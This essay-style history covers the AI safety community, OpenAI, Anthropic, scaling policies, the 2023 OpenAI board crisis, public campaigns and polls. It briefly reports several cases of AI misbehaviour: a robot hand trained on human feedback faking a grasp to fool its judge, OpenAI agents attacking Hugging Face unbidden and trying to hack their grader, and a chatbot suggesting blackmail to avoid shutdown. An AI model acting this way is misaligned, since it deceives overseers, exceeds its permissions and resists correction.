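Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that disclosure was not enough, because Open Philanthropy did not require staff with a conflict of interest to withdraw from a decision. From August 2017, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such relationships. The critics also pointed out that both Amodeis became vice-presidents at OpenAI and then left to found Anthropic, and that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic.

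Karnofsky's ties to OpenAI weaken one step of his argument for the grant. Open Philanthropy had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind as the most important companies largely on the advice of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. Their view of OpenAI's importance turned out to be right, but a funder about to make its largest grant in the field should have wanted that view from people with nothing to gain. The ties do not prove that Karnofsky recommended the grant for personal reasons, and his argument would make sense even if he had known nobody at OpenAI.

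It is harder to judge whether the seat made OpenAI safer. Karnofsky has defended it as a way to help with governance at a crucial early stage. He gave up the seat in 2021, when his wife's company became a competitor. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board that year.

### Training on human feedback

The safety researchers at OpenAI had their largest effect through a training method. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and Legg were among six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who worked on how to train a system towards a goal that nobody can write down, a problem close to those in *Concrete Problems*. In their method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a person picks the better of two short clips of the system's behaviour. A separate model learns from many such choices to predict what the person would prefer, and the system is then trained to score well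 with that model. About 900 choices, made in less than an hour, taught a simulated figure to do a backflip. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, which needed it because a model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with a list of similar questions, as often appears online. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model. ChatGPT, released that November, was trained the same way.

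Training with human feedback rewards whatever looks good to the person judging. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it only seemed to be holding the ball. Christiano saw human feedback as a first step towards supervising systems that people can't easily check, but AI companies made it a standard part of building their products.

### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

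By 2020 a group around Dario Amodei was convinced that language models would keep improving with more data and computing power. They had good evidence from leading the work on GPT-3 and measuring how predictably performance rose with scale. They also believed that scale alone would not give a model good values, so safety work had to grow with the models.

OpenAI had created a for-profit arm in 2019 and taken $1 billion from Microsoft. Many reports attributed the split to the Microsoft deal, but Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that this was false. He said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. This is one side's account, with little detail about which decisions the two sides disagreed on.

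The Amodeis, Chris Olah and several colleagues started Anthropic in early 2021. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million, and the following year Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX invested $500 million. Most of Anthropic's early money therefore came from people in or close to the community. The founders registered it as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. They later set up a trust whose members own no shares but have the right to choose a growing number of directors.

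Their strategy was to build leading models and compete on safety as well as performance, so that rivals would feel pressure to copy good practices. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". It requires Anthropic to stay near the front, which is in tension with the wish not to speed up other developers. In 2022 Anthropic kept an early version of its chatbot Claude for research instead of releasing it. By March 2024 it was advertising a model that beat GPT-4 on the tests Anthropic published, and people in the community were arguing over whether the founders had once promised not to release a model that outdid its rivals.

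### Responsible scaling policies

The best example of a practice that rivals copied is the *responsible scaling policy*, a company's written promise to match its safeguards to what its models can do. The nonprofit now called METR developed the idea, and Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. The procedure works as follows:

1. Choose a dangerous capability and measure it. For biological weapons, testers might compare how well people plan an attack with the model's help and with only the internet. They repeat the tests as models grow. Anthropic's first policy required this whenever the effective computation used in training had increased fourfold, and at least every three months.
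2. Set a threshold in advance, such as the point at which the model would substantially help someone with ordinary scientific training to make a weapon.
3. Require particular safeguards for any model above the threshold. These include filters that block dangerous answers and security that stops thieves from copying the model.
4. If the safeguards are not ready, delay the release or stop training more capable models until they are.

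The last step gives the policy its force, because without it a company that was behind on safeguards could carry on. Writing the threshold down early also matters, because a company that waits until it has a valuable model to decide how much danger is acceptable will be tempted to choose a convenient answer.

Anthropic first applied stricter safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. In one trial, people using the model to plan how to acquire biological weapons scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic was not sure that the model had crossed the threshold for the safeguards, but applied them because it could not rule that out. The company followed its rule despite some burden, though it had also written the rule, run the trial and interpreted the result itself.

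OpenAI published its own version in December 2023, grading several kinds of risk from low to critical. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Four days later, at a government summit in Seoul, sixteen companies committed to publishing similar policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They included Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the threshold.

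An idea from a small nonprofit had spread to most of the leading companies in eight months, which is probably the community's clearest success in changing how they work. But the commitments were voluntary. Each company chose its own thresholds, some missed the deadline, and companies faced no penalty for rewriting a policy that became inconvenient.

### The board against the staff

OpenAI had a stronger safeguard on paper. A nonprofit board controlled the business, and its directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to its investors. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman as chief executive.

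Four of OpenAI's six directors voted to fire Sam Altman: Sutskever, Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples. Sutskever later testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the other directors, in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying.

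Altman's removal lasted five days. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to come with him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept, including Sutskever, who had changed sides. The employees had a financial interest in Altman's return, because a planned sale of staff shares valued the company at around $86 billion. The directors asked Amodei whether he would take over and merge OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. Altman came back, and only D'Angelo kept his seat among the four directors who had voted against him.

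Landau-Taylor calls the OpenAI board's firing of Altman a failed attempt by "AI Doomers" to eject him. Two of the directors, Toner and McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, but the rest of the evidence is mixed. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of that review. The board depended on Altman to know what the company was building, so his honesty also mattered for safety. Toner has since said that he repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

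The directors also handled Altman's firing badly. They told almost nobody in advance and gave employees who might have sympathised no reason to do so. But a better explanation might not have saved them. The board had the legal right to choose who ran OpenAI, but the company could do very little without Microsoft, which supplied its computers, or its staff, who could work elsewhere.

Safety researchers soon found how little they could do as employees. In July 2023 OpenAI had created a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had also co-written the human-feedback paper, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. But if OpenAI's computing power grew 4.2-fold each year, as fast as the largest training runs had been growing, a fifth of its 2023 supply would be less than 0.1% of its supply four years later (0.2/4.2⁴ ≈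 0.0006).

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He went to Anthropic, and John Schulman, who had co-founded OpenAI and co-written *Concrete Problems*, followed in August. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence.

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had refused, though he believed this would cost his family most of its wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after the report. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked the companies to let staff raise safety concerns in public without retaliation.

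The threat to resign had worked for Altman's supporters because nearly every employee made it at once. A few dozen safety researchers could embarrass OpenAI, and they won back the right to speak, but the company could keep developing its models without them.

### Did the community speed up the race?

People who feared AI helped to found three of the companies racing to build it, and Landau-Taylor argues that they made the danger worse. He writes that the community inspired ambitious people to build superintelligence by persuading them that it was possible and enormously powerful.

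Landau-Taylor points out that Thiel found DeepMind through Yudkowsky's institute, that Musk and Sutskever signed the Puerto Rico letter months before they co-founded OpenAI, and that Open Philanthropy then gave OpenAI money and credibility. From 2015, the organisers of effective altruism conferences also invited the companies' leaders to speak and recruit. Landau-Taylor adds that the outcome was foreseeable. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, whether raising awareness might encourage the research they feared. Both agreed that it might, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm.

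Researchers who cared about safety led the work on GPT-3, showed the industry that spending more on computing would reliably produce better models, and helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT pleasant to use. ChatGPT set off the commercial race. Google already had a comparable chatbot in 2022 but had been reluctant to release it to the public.

It is much less clear what would have happened without them. Neural networks were improving quickly by 2012, and Google, Facebook and Baidu were all hiring researchers before OpenAI existed. Google staff invented the transformer, the network design behind modern chatbots, in 2017. Tallinn's 1% stake in DeepMind was hardly decisive, and Musk traces OpenAI to Page's insult rather than to anything Yudkowsky wrote. Christiano made a similar argument about human feedback in 2023. He thought others would soon have found ways to make language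 models useful, and that researchers needed to solve the simple version of the problem before they could work on harder ones.

These replies suggest that the community made the race start earlier and influenced who led it, but did not cause it. A few years' difference would matter little for most technologies, but it matters to people who think humanity needs those years to learn how to control AI. The charge is therefore most serious if the community's own assumptions are right. Landau-Taylor himself sees no reason to expect superintelligence soon.

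The other defence is that the race would have happened anyway, with fewer people inside the companies who cared about the risks. The companies would probably have had smaller safety teams and no scaling policies. This argument has some force, but it depends on those people being able to restrain a company when restraint is expensive, and the OpenAI board's defeat in 2023 is evidence against that.

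### The calls to slow down in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, the first company to promise to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, rewrote its scaling policy and dropped that commitment. Under the new version it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change has some logic, since a company that stops alone may simply hand the lead to a less careful one. But the promise was supposed to hold even when companies were racing each other.

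Later that year company leaders began asking for rules that would bind their rivals too. In July Hassabis proposed an American standards body modelled on the private watchdog that regulates Wall Street brokers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

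Employees of AI companies also signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei linked to in an essay that September. He had built his company on the view that careful developers should stay at the frontier, but he now wanted all frontier developers to move more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for this change of mind. The first is that AI had begun, roughly that summer, to speed up the development of its own successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to, and had tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars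 in damage.

He proposed three measures:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree.
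- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei does not regret ignoring earlier calls for a pause. He argues that researchers in 2023 would have had little to do with the extra time, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. Models in 2026 misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is reasonable for experiments on the models themselves, but weaker for laws, evaluators and international agreements, which take years to set up and could have benefited from an earlier start.

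Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had just reported two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. A company in the lead has less to lose from a general slowdown than the companies trying to catch up. Amodei wants laws, but he argues that they take time and that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Given what became of Anthropic's own voluntary pledge, Karpf has the stronger argument. Outside evaluators would help only if they were truly independent, and Amodei's example,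 METR, has close personal ties both to the companies and to Coefficient Giving, the favourite target of the companies' critics.

Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while Chinese officials and state media treated Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold China back. They had some reason to, since Amodei also wanted tighter controls on advanced chip sales to China.

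Even the company leaders who praised the essay may have meant different things by their praise. Musk endorsed it but added that research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test.

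## How the warnings reached the public

Before 2023 the news media treated superhuman AI mostly as a curiosity. National Public Radio reported on a group preparing for it in 2011, when the subject was still "science fiction", as a presenter recalled when introducing Kaste's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*. Then it became front-page news within six months:

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
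- 14 March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model.
- 28 March: The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- 29 March: *Time* published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to shut such work down altogether.
- 1 May: The *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google and was warning about AI.
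- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on extinction, signed by the heads of the leading AI companies.

ChatGPT did the most to help the warnings reach the public. It let anyone with a web browser try an advanced AI system, so people hearing a warning about where the technology was heading no longer had to rely on a specialist's description of it. AI companies also began competing in public. When Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today".

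### The pause letter

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the open letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories did not help draft it and first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause had to be verifiable and include every key developer. If the companies did not act quickly, governments were to impose one. Companies and outside experts would use the time to agree on safety rules. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.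 They did not ask anyone to withdraw existing products or stop most AI research.

Business Insider counted 1,125 names in the first days on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) open letter calling for a pause on AI development, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. FLI's page now shows 31,810. Someone had shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and pranksters added false signatures. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, they used the names of Yann LeCun and China's president, Xi Jinping. FLI then tightened its checks, and its staff now confirm signatures by email, filter out duplicates and review the names.

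Many of the genuine signatories did not want or expect what the letter demanded. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec contacted 143 early signatories and heard from 37. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents signed because they thought AI was moving too fast and wanted regulators and the public to notice. One thought the letter would give companies an excuse to be cautious. The sample is small and the study has not been peer reviewed, but FLI also acknowledged that many signatories disagreed with parts of the text. The number of signatures is therefore better evidence of concern about the speed of AI development than of fear of extinction.

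Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work FLI had cited. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). FLI suggested using the amount of computation in a training run, which was sensible but hard to apply because OpenAI had not disclosed the figure for GPT-4.

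Mitchell also joined Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major in a reply published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media, but argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" took attention away from the companies responsible for present harms, including exploiting workers and taking data without permission. They blamed longtermism for these priorities.

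Their claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms is slightly overstated, because the letter mentioned propaganda, lost jobs and the power of unelected technology leaders. But it did not mention discrimination or the workers who filter disturbing material for AI companies, and a pause on future models would not have helped people whom existing systems were already harming. FLI replied that it cared about both present and future harms and had supported laws on present ones.

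Other critics suspected Musk of trying to slow his competitors. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said Musk had no role in drafting the letter. PC Gamer describes the Musk Foundation as FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million, but Vitalik Buterin's cryptocurrency gift that year was nominally worth more than 150 times as much. The suspicion about Musk's own motives was more reasonable, because reports soon emerged that he was backing a rival to ChatGPT.

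FLI's answer on foreign competition was less convincing. It argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but also admitted that the rules and institutions it wanted would take longer. A pause long enough to finish that work would have given rivals more time to catch up. In any case, no leading company paused.

### Yudkowsky and Hinton

Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it was "asking for too little". In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He expected a sufficiently powerful AI, built under the conditions of the time, to kill everyone on Earth, so he argued that governments should be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the ban, even at some risk of war.

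*Facing AI Extinction* (Krueger, 2023) recounts that when a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether everyone would die from AI, she could not help laughing. Yudkowsky had spent two decades on the subject, but officials could easily dismiss him because he had no academic post and had never built a leading AI system.

Hinton was much harder to dismiss. His work on neural networks underlies modern AI, and he had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and LeCun. He had thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Fortune (2023) reports that in interviews after leaving Google, he said he had "suddenly switched" his view and now thought they were close. He said he had resigned so that he could discuss the danger without worrying about the effect on Google, which he thought had behaved responsibly.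 Bernie Sanders, Musk and the White House contacted him within days, according to The Decoder (2023).

Bengio had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but after ChatGPT he thought it might take only a few years or a couple of decades. He helped the Future of Life Institute with its pause letter and, unlike Hinton, signed it.

In 2015 sceptics could complain that the best-known people raising the alarm were not AI researchers. That objection no longer held once Hinton and Bengio also gave warnings. The scientific question remained unsettled, since LeCun knew the technology equally well and thought the fears were misplaced. Hinton's resignation persuaded people to listen, but he had no particular remedy to offer.

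### The one-sentence statement

In the next public warning, signatories declared that the world should treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", on a level with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, the Montreal professor who had criticised his colleagues for avoiding academic journals, later told Canadian members of parliament that he had initiated the statement. The Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks had co-founded the year before, circulated and published it.

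| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 28 March 2023, though dated 22 March | 30 May 2023 |
| Length | More than 500 words | 22 words |
| Request | A six-month pause, then new safety rules and laws | Priority for reducing the risk, with no particular policy |
| Early signatures | More than 1,000 | More than 350 |
| Checks | Tightened after false names appeared | Email confirmation or personal contact |
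| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed |

Hendrycks told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that he had kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about the exact dangers and remedies could still sign. He said a list of 30 policies would have diluted the message. The centre first showed the statement to Hinton and a few other prominent experts before it spread to the companies.

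The brevity also explains why Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei could sign the new statement. It committed them to nothing, whereas FLI had asked them to stop their most important work and trust their rivals to do the same. OpenAI's leaders had proposed an international safety body the week before, and Altman had already asked Congress for government licences. Other signatories included Bill Gates, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and several professors at Chinese universities, but Meta's leaders did not sign.

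The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says it aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. Researchers who privately fear extinction may keep quiet because they expect their colleagues to laugh, even if most of those colleagues share the fear. A public list of names lets them all discover at once that they are not alone. Krueger told the Canadian parliament that the subject had been taboo for most of his time in the field and that researchers had feared for their careers if they raised it.

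The tone changed quickly. When a reporter asked Jean-Pierre about the new statement, she answered seriously that the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at it "very carefully".

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company leaders among them should shut down their data centres. If the danger depended on a further scientific advance, they argued, the harms AI was already causing were more urgent. Like the sceptics of 2016, they assumed that a distant danger could be dealt with later.

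Two of their other points are harder to answer. People who misuse AI could cause the same harms much sooner than an AI acting on its own. And the executives were warning of a danger they were creating, while proposing rules that could strengthen their own position.

The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) raised a similar suspicion, quoting the paper's technology columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that doomsaying about AI's power served Altman's marketing. Marketing cannot explain why Hinton and Bengio signed, since neither had a product to sell. Altman had also expressed the same fear privately to Musk in 2015, before OpenAI existed, which suggests he was sincere, although a sincere warning can still serve as marketing.

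The newspaper also reports a complaint that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque, and notes that the center did not immediately answer a question about it. Some of this funding was already public, because Open Philanthropy had disclosed a grant of about $5 million the year before. Hendrycks responded to the charge that extinction distracted from present harms by saying that societies can manage several risks at once. That is true, but politicians have limited time, and the statement gave no guidance on how to divide it between those risks.

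### What the polls measured

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) claimed public support too, citing a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future. Ipsos had surveyed 4,415 adults for Reuters that month. Reuters described the 61% in one place as believing that AI could threaten civilisation and in another as believing that it posed risks to humanity. Someone worried about propaganda could agree that AI poses risks to humanity without thinking that it might kill everyone.

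Later polls differ in sponsor as well as wording. YouGov and the Pew Research Center do not campaign on AI. Rethink Priorities is a research group with roots in effective altruism, the AI Policy Institute campaigns for regulation, and FLI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence for now.

| Date | Sponsor | Americans surveyed | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 adults | Support for a six-month pause | 69% for |
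| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | About 2,400 adults | Support for a pause | 51% for, 25% against |
| June 2023 | Rethink Priorities | About 2,400 adults | Agreement with the extinction statement | 59% agree, 26% disagree |
| July 2023 | AI Policy Institute | 1,001 voters | Slow AI down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| August 2023 | Pew | 11,201 adults | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited |
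| June 2025 | Pew | 5,023 adults | Same question | 50% more concerned than excited |
| October 2025 | FLI | 2,000 adults | When superhuman AI should be developed | 64% not until proven safe, or never |

The first two rows show how much support can vary between polls on the same proposal in the same month. Before asking the question, YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Rethink Priorities used different wording and found 18 points less support. Differences between the samples may explain some of the gap, but an introduction like YouGov's probably raises support.

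Pew's surveys are the best guide to change over time because Pew asks the same question each time and does not suggest a policy. The share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, then barely moved for two years. The events of 2023 coincided with this lasting shift in mood, but Pew did not ask about extinction, and people may have been reacting to ChatGPT rather than to the warnings.

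None of these answers shows how much people care compared with other things. In its April 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities also asked which of several threats was most likely to cause human extinction. Only about 4% chose AI, compared with about 42% for nuclear war. In 2025, the Seismic Foundation, made up of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries. Existential risk came last among their concerns about AI, below jobs and human relationships. This result is more credible because it was unwelcome to the survey's funders. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that existential risk came last in every demographic group.

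The public has become more hostile to AI in general. Transformer cites an NBC News poll from early 2026 in which American voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. In Britain, 72% of people in the Ada Lovelace Institute's latest survey said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. A politician could satisfy most of these people with rules on jobs, fraud and children's safety, without mentioning superintelligence.

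### Protests, a book and paid videos

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software developer, founded PauseAI in 2023 to campaign for an international halt to the most powerful AI systems. It welcomes anyone who supports that demand, whatever their worry about AI, and forbids members to break the law. Its protests have usually been small. Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch, once explained that people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*.

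Some activists wanted to be harder to ignore. In 2025, a handful of people in the San Francisco area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence. Michaël Trazzi spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, after deciding that a brief PauseAI protest put no pressure on a company. In March 2026, he organised a march to Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

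Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, and so cannot choose precisely what goals a system will have. The rest of their argument largely follows Bostrom's, but they wrote for a general audience and demanded an international ban. The book became a bestseller. FLI's statement that autumn calling for a prohibition on superintelligence has gathered 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

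Funders also began paying people who already had an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes several schemes:

- ControlAI, a British campaign group, had just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million.
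- FLI has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on them.
- The Frame Fellowship supports experienced creators for eight weeks, during which 60% of their output must concern AI's effects on society.

Paying established creators attracts attention, but view counts do not measure whether anyone changed their mind. SciShow presenter Hank Green took the sponsorship and still leans towards thinking that "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Pew conducted its 2025 survey before much of this campaign, so the results cannot measure the campaign's effect either.

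The search for viewers can also distort the message. Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video attracted little interest until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", which he took from a detail deep in the research paper. It then got 10 million views.

### The dispute over public campaigning

For years the community deliberately avoided publicity, partly because it feared encouraging people to build superintelligence. By 2025 that argument was much weaker, because companies were openly racing to build it. The remaining disagreement is about whether a popular movement would help pass useful laws.

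Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks a popular movement for AI safety would do more harm than good. In his view, the community's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run movement could damage both. New allies would bring their own demands, such as a ban on new data centres, and the resulting laws might not address extinction. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expects well-meaning people with a poor grasp of the problem to take over the movement. His example is the debate over data centres' water use, in which the two sides can hardly agree about the facts.

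Alex McCoy, who recruits left-wing allies for the advocacy group Humans First, answers that Congress will pass laws on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape them. The companies have far more money than the AI safety community, so he thinks the community can win only by allying with people who fear for their jobs or their children. John Sherman, a former television producer who campaigns on extinction risk, calls such concerns "side roads" to the same destination.

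Sherman's own career shows the danger to credibility. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the laboratories down.

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack, but OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". One case is weak evidence that warnings about extinction cause violence, and Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people a better outlet. Even so, the attack hurts peaceful campaigners politically,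 because opponents can now associate them with it.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, offers some evidence that confrontation can work. The group Insulate Britain blocked major roads and was widely disliked, but her organisation found that it drew attention to home insulation and helped more moderate groups win policy changes. This is only one case, and Rogers accepts that violence can bring down a whole movement.

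Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks many people in the movement are too close to the AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. The extinction statement supports his complaint. It was the insiders' greatest publicity success, and company leaders could sign it because it required nothing of them.

Leicht's warning seems most convincing about what the message should be, and his opponents' case about the need for allies. The community's main concern comes last in surveys, so it can't expect voters to press for it unprompted, and the surprise of the 2023 expert warnings has already had most of its effect. The community therefore needs allies, but the difficulty is gaining them without losing focus on that concern.

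FLI is already trying. Sanders, labour unions and the conservative strategist Steve Bannon all backed a declaration it promoted in March 2026, with headings such as "Keeping Humans In Charge". That month Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with FLI on training crisis counsellors and creating a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. As Leicht objects, the form will do nothing to prevent superintelligence, but FLI now has a working relationship with the government of a large state, three years after its pause letter failed to stop any company.

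## Fellows, think tanks and officials in Washington

In early 2023 members of Congress and federal agencies suddenly needed advice on AI, and few of them employed anyone who could give it. Open Philanthropy had been funding this kind of expertise since 2019, first through a think tank at Georgetown University and later through a fellowship program and the RAND Corporation. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that included a reporting rule much like one a RAND researcher had proposed to the Senate six weeks earlier. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

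### The Georgetown centre

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to open the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* names Jason Matheny as the center's founding director. Matheny had run the research agency of the American intelligence services. He had also co-chaired the task force that wrote the government's AI research plan in 2016, when hardly anyone in the AI safety community had a foothold in Washington.

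Matheny said at the launch that demand for analysis of AI policy had grown much faster than supply. Much of that demand concerned military competition with China. Open Philanthropy was more worried about accidents and arms races, and thought national-security officials often confused being ahead in a technology with being safe from it. It funded a centre that could answer the questions officials were already asking, and hoped that officials would be well advised when they faced harder questions later.

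Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) lists risks of the grant. It might be premature, because nobody yet understood the risks of advanced AI well enough to give useful advice. The centre might also draw attention to the subject and so bring about regulation too early, which Open Philanthropy thought could do harm, a fear it had also expressed in 2015. In 2023, several people it had funded were asking Congress for regulation.

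One of CSET's stated goals was to prepare people for important policy jobs, and members of its founding team soon took such jobs themselves. Matheny joined the Biden White House in 2021. So did Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who later became the White House's special adviser on AI. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, joined OpenAI's board the same year. Open Philanthropy had warned that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left, but in August 2021, after his departure, it recommended another $38.9 million. Together with a smaller grant that January, this brought its total for CSET to about $102 million.

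In 2022 Matheny became president of RAND, which had advised the American government for about 75 years and ran four research centres for it. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he used it for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records another $10.5 million that October on the same terms. Open Philanthropy also gave $14 million for biosecurity. Because the funder did not choose the projects, these gifts depended on its trust in Matheny. They also gave the AI safety community access to an institution that officials had long relied on.

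### How a Horizon fellowship works

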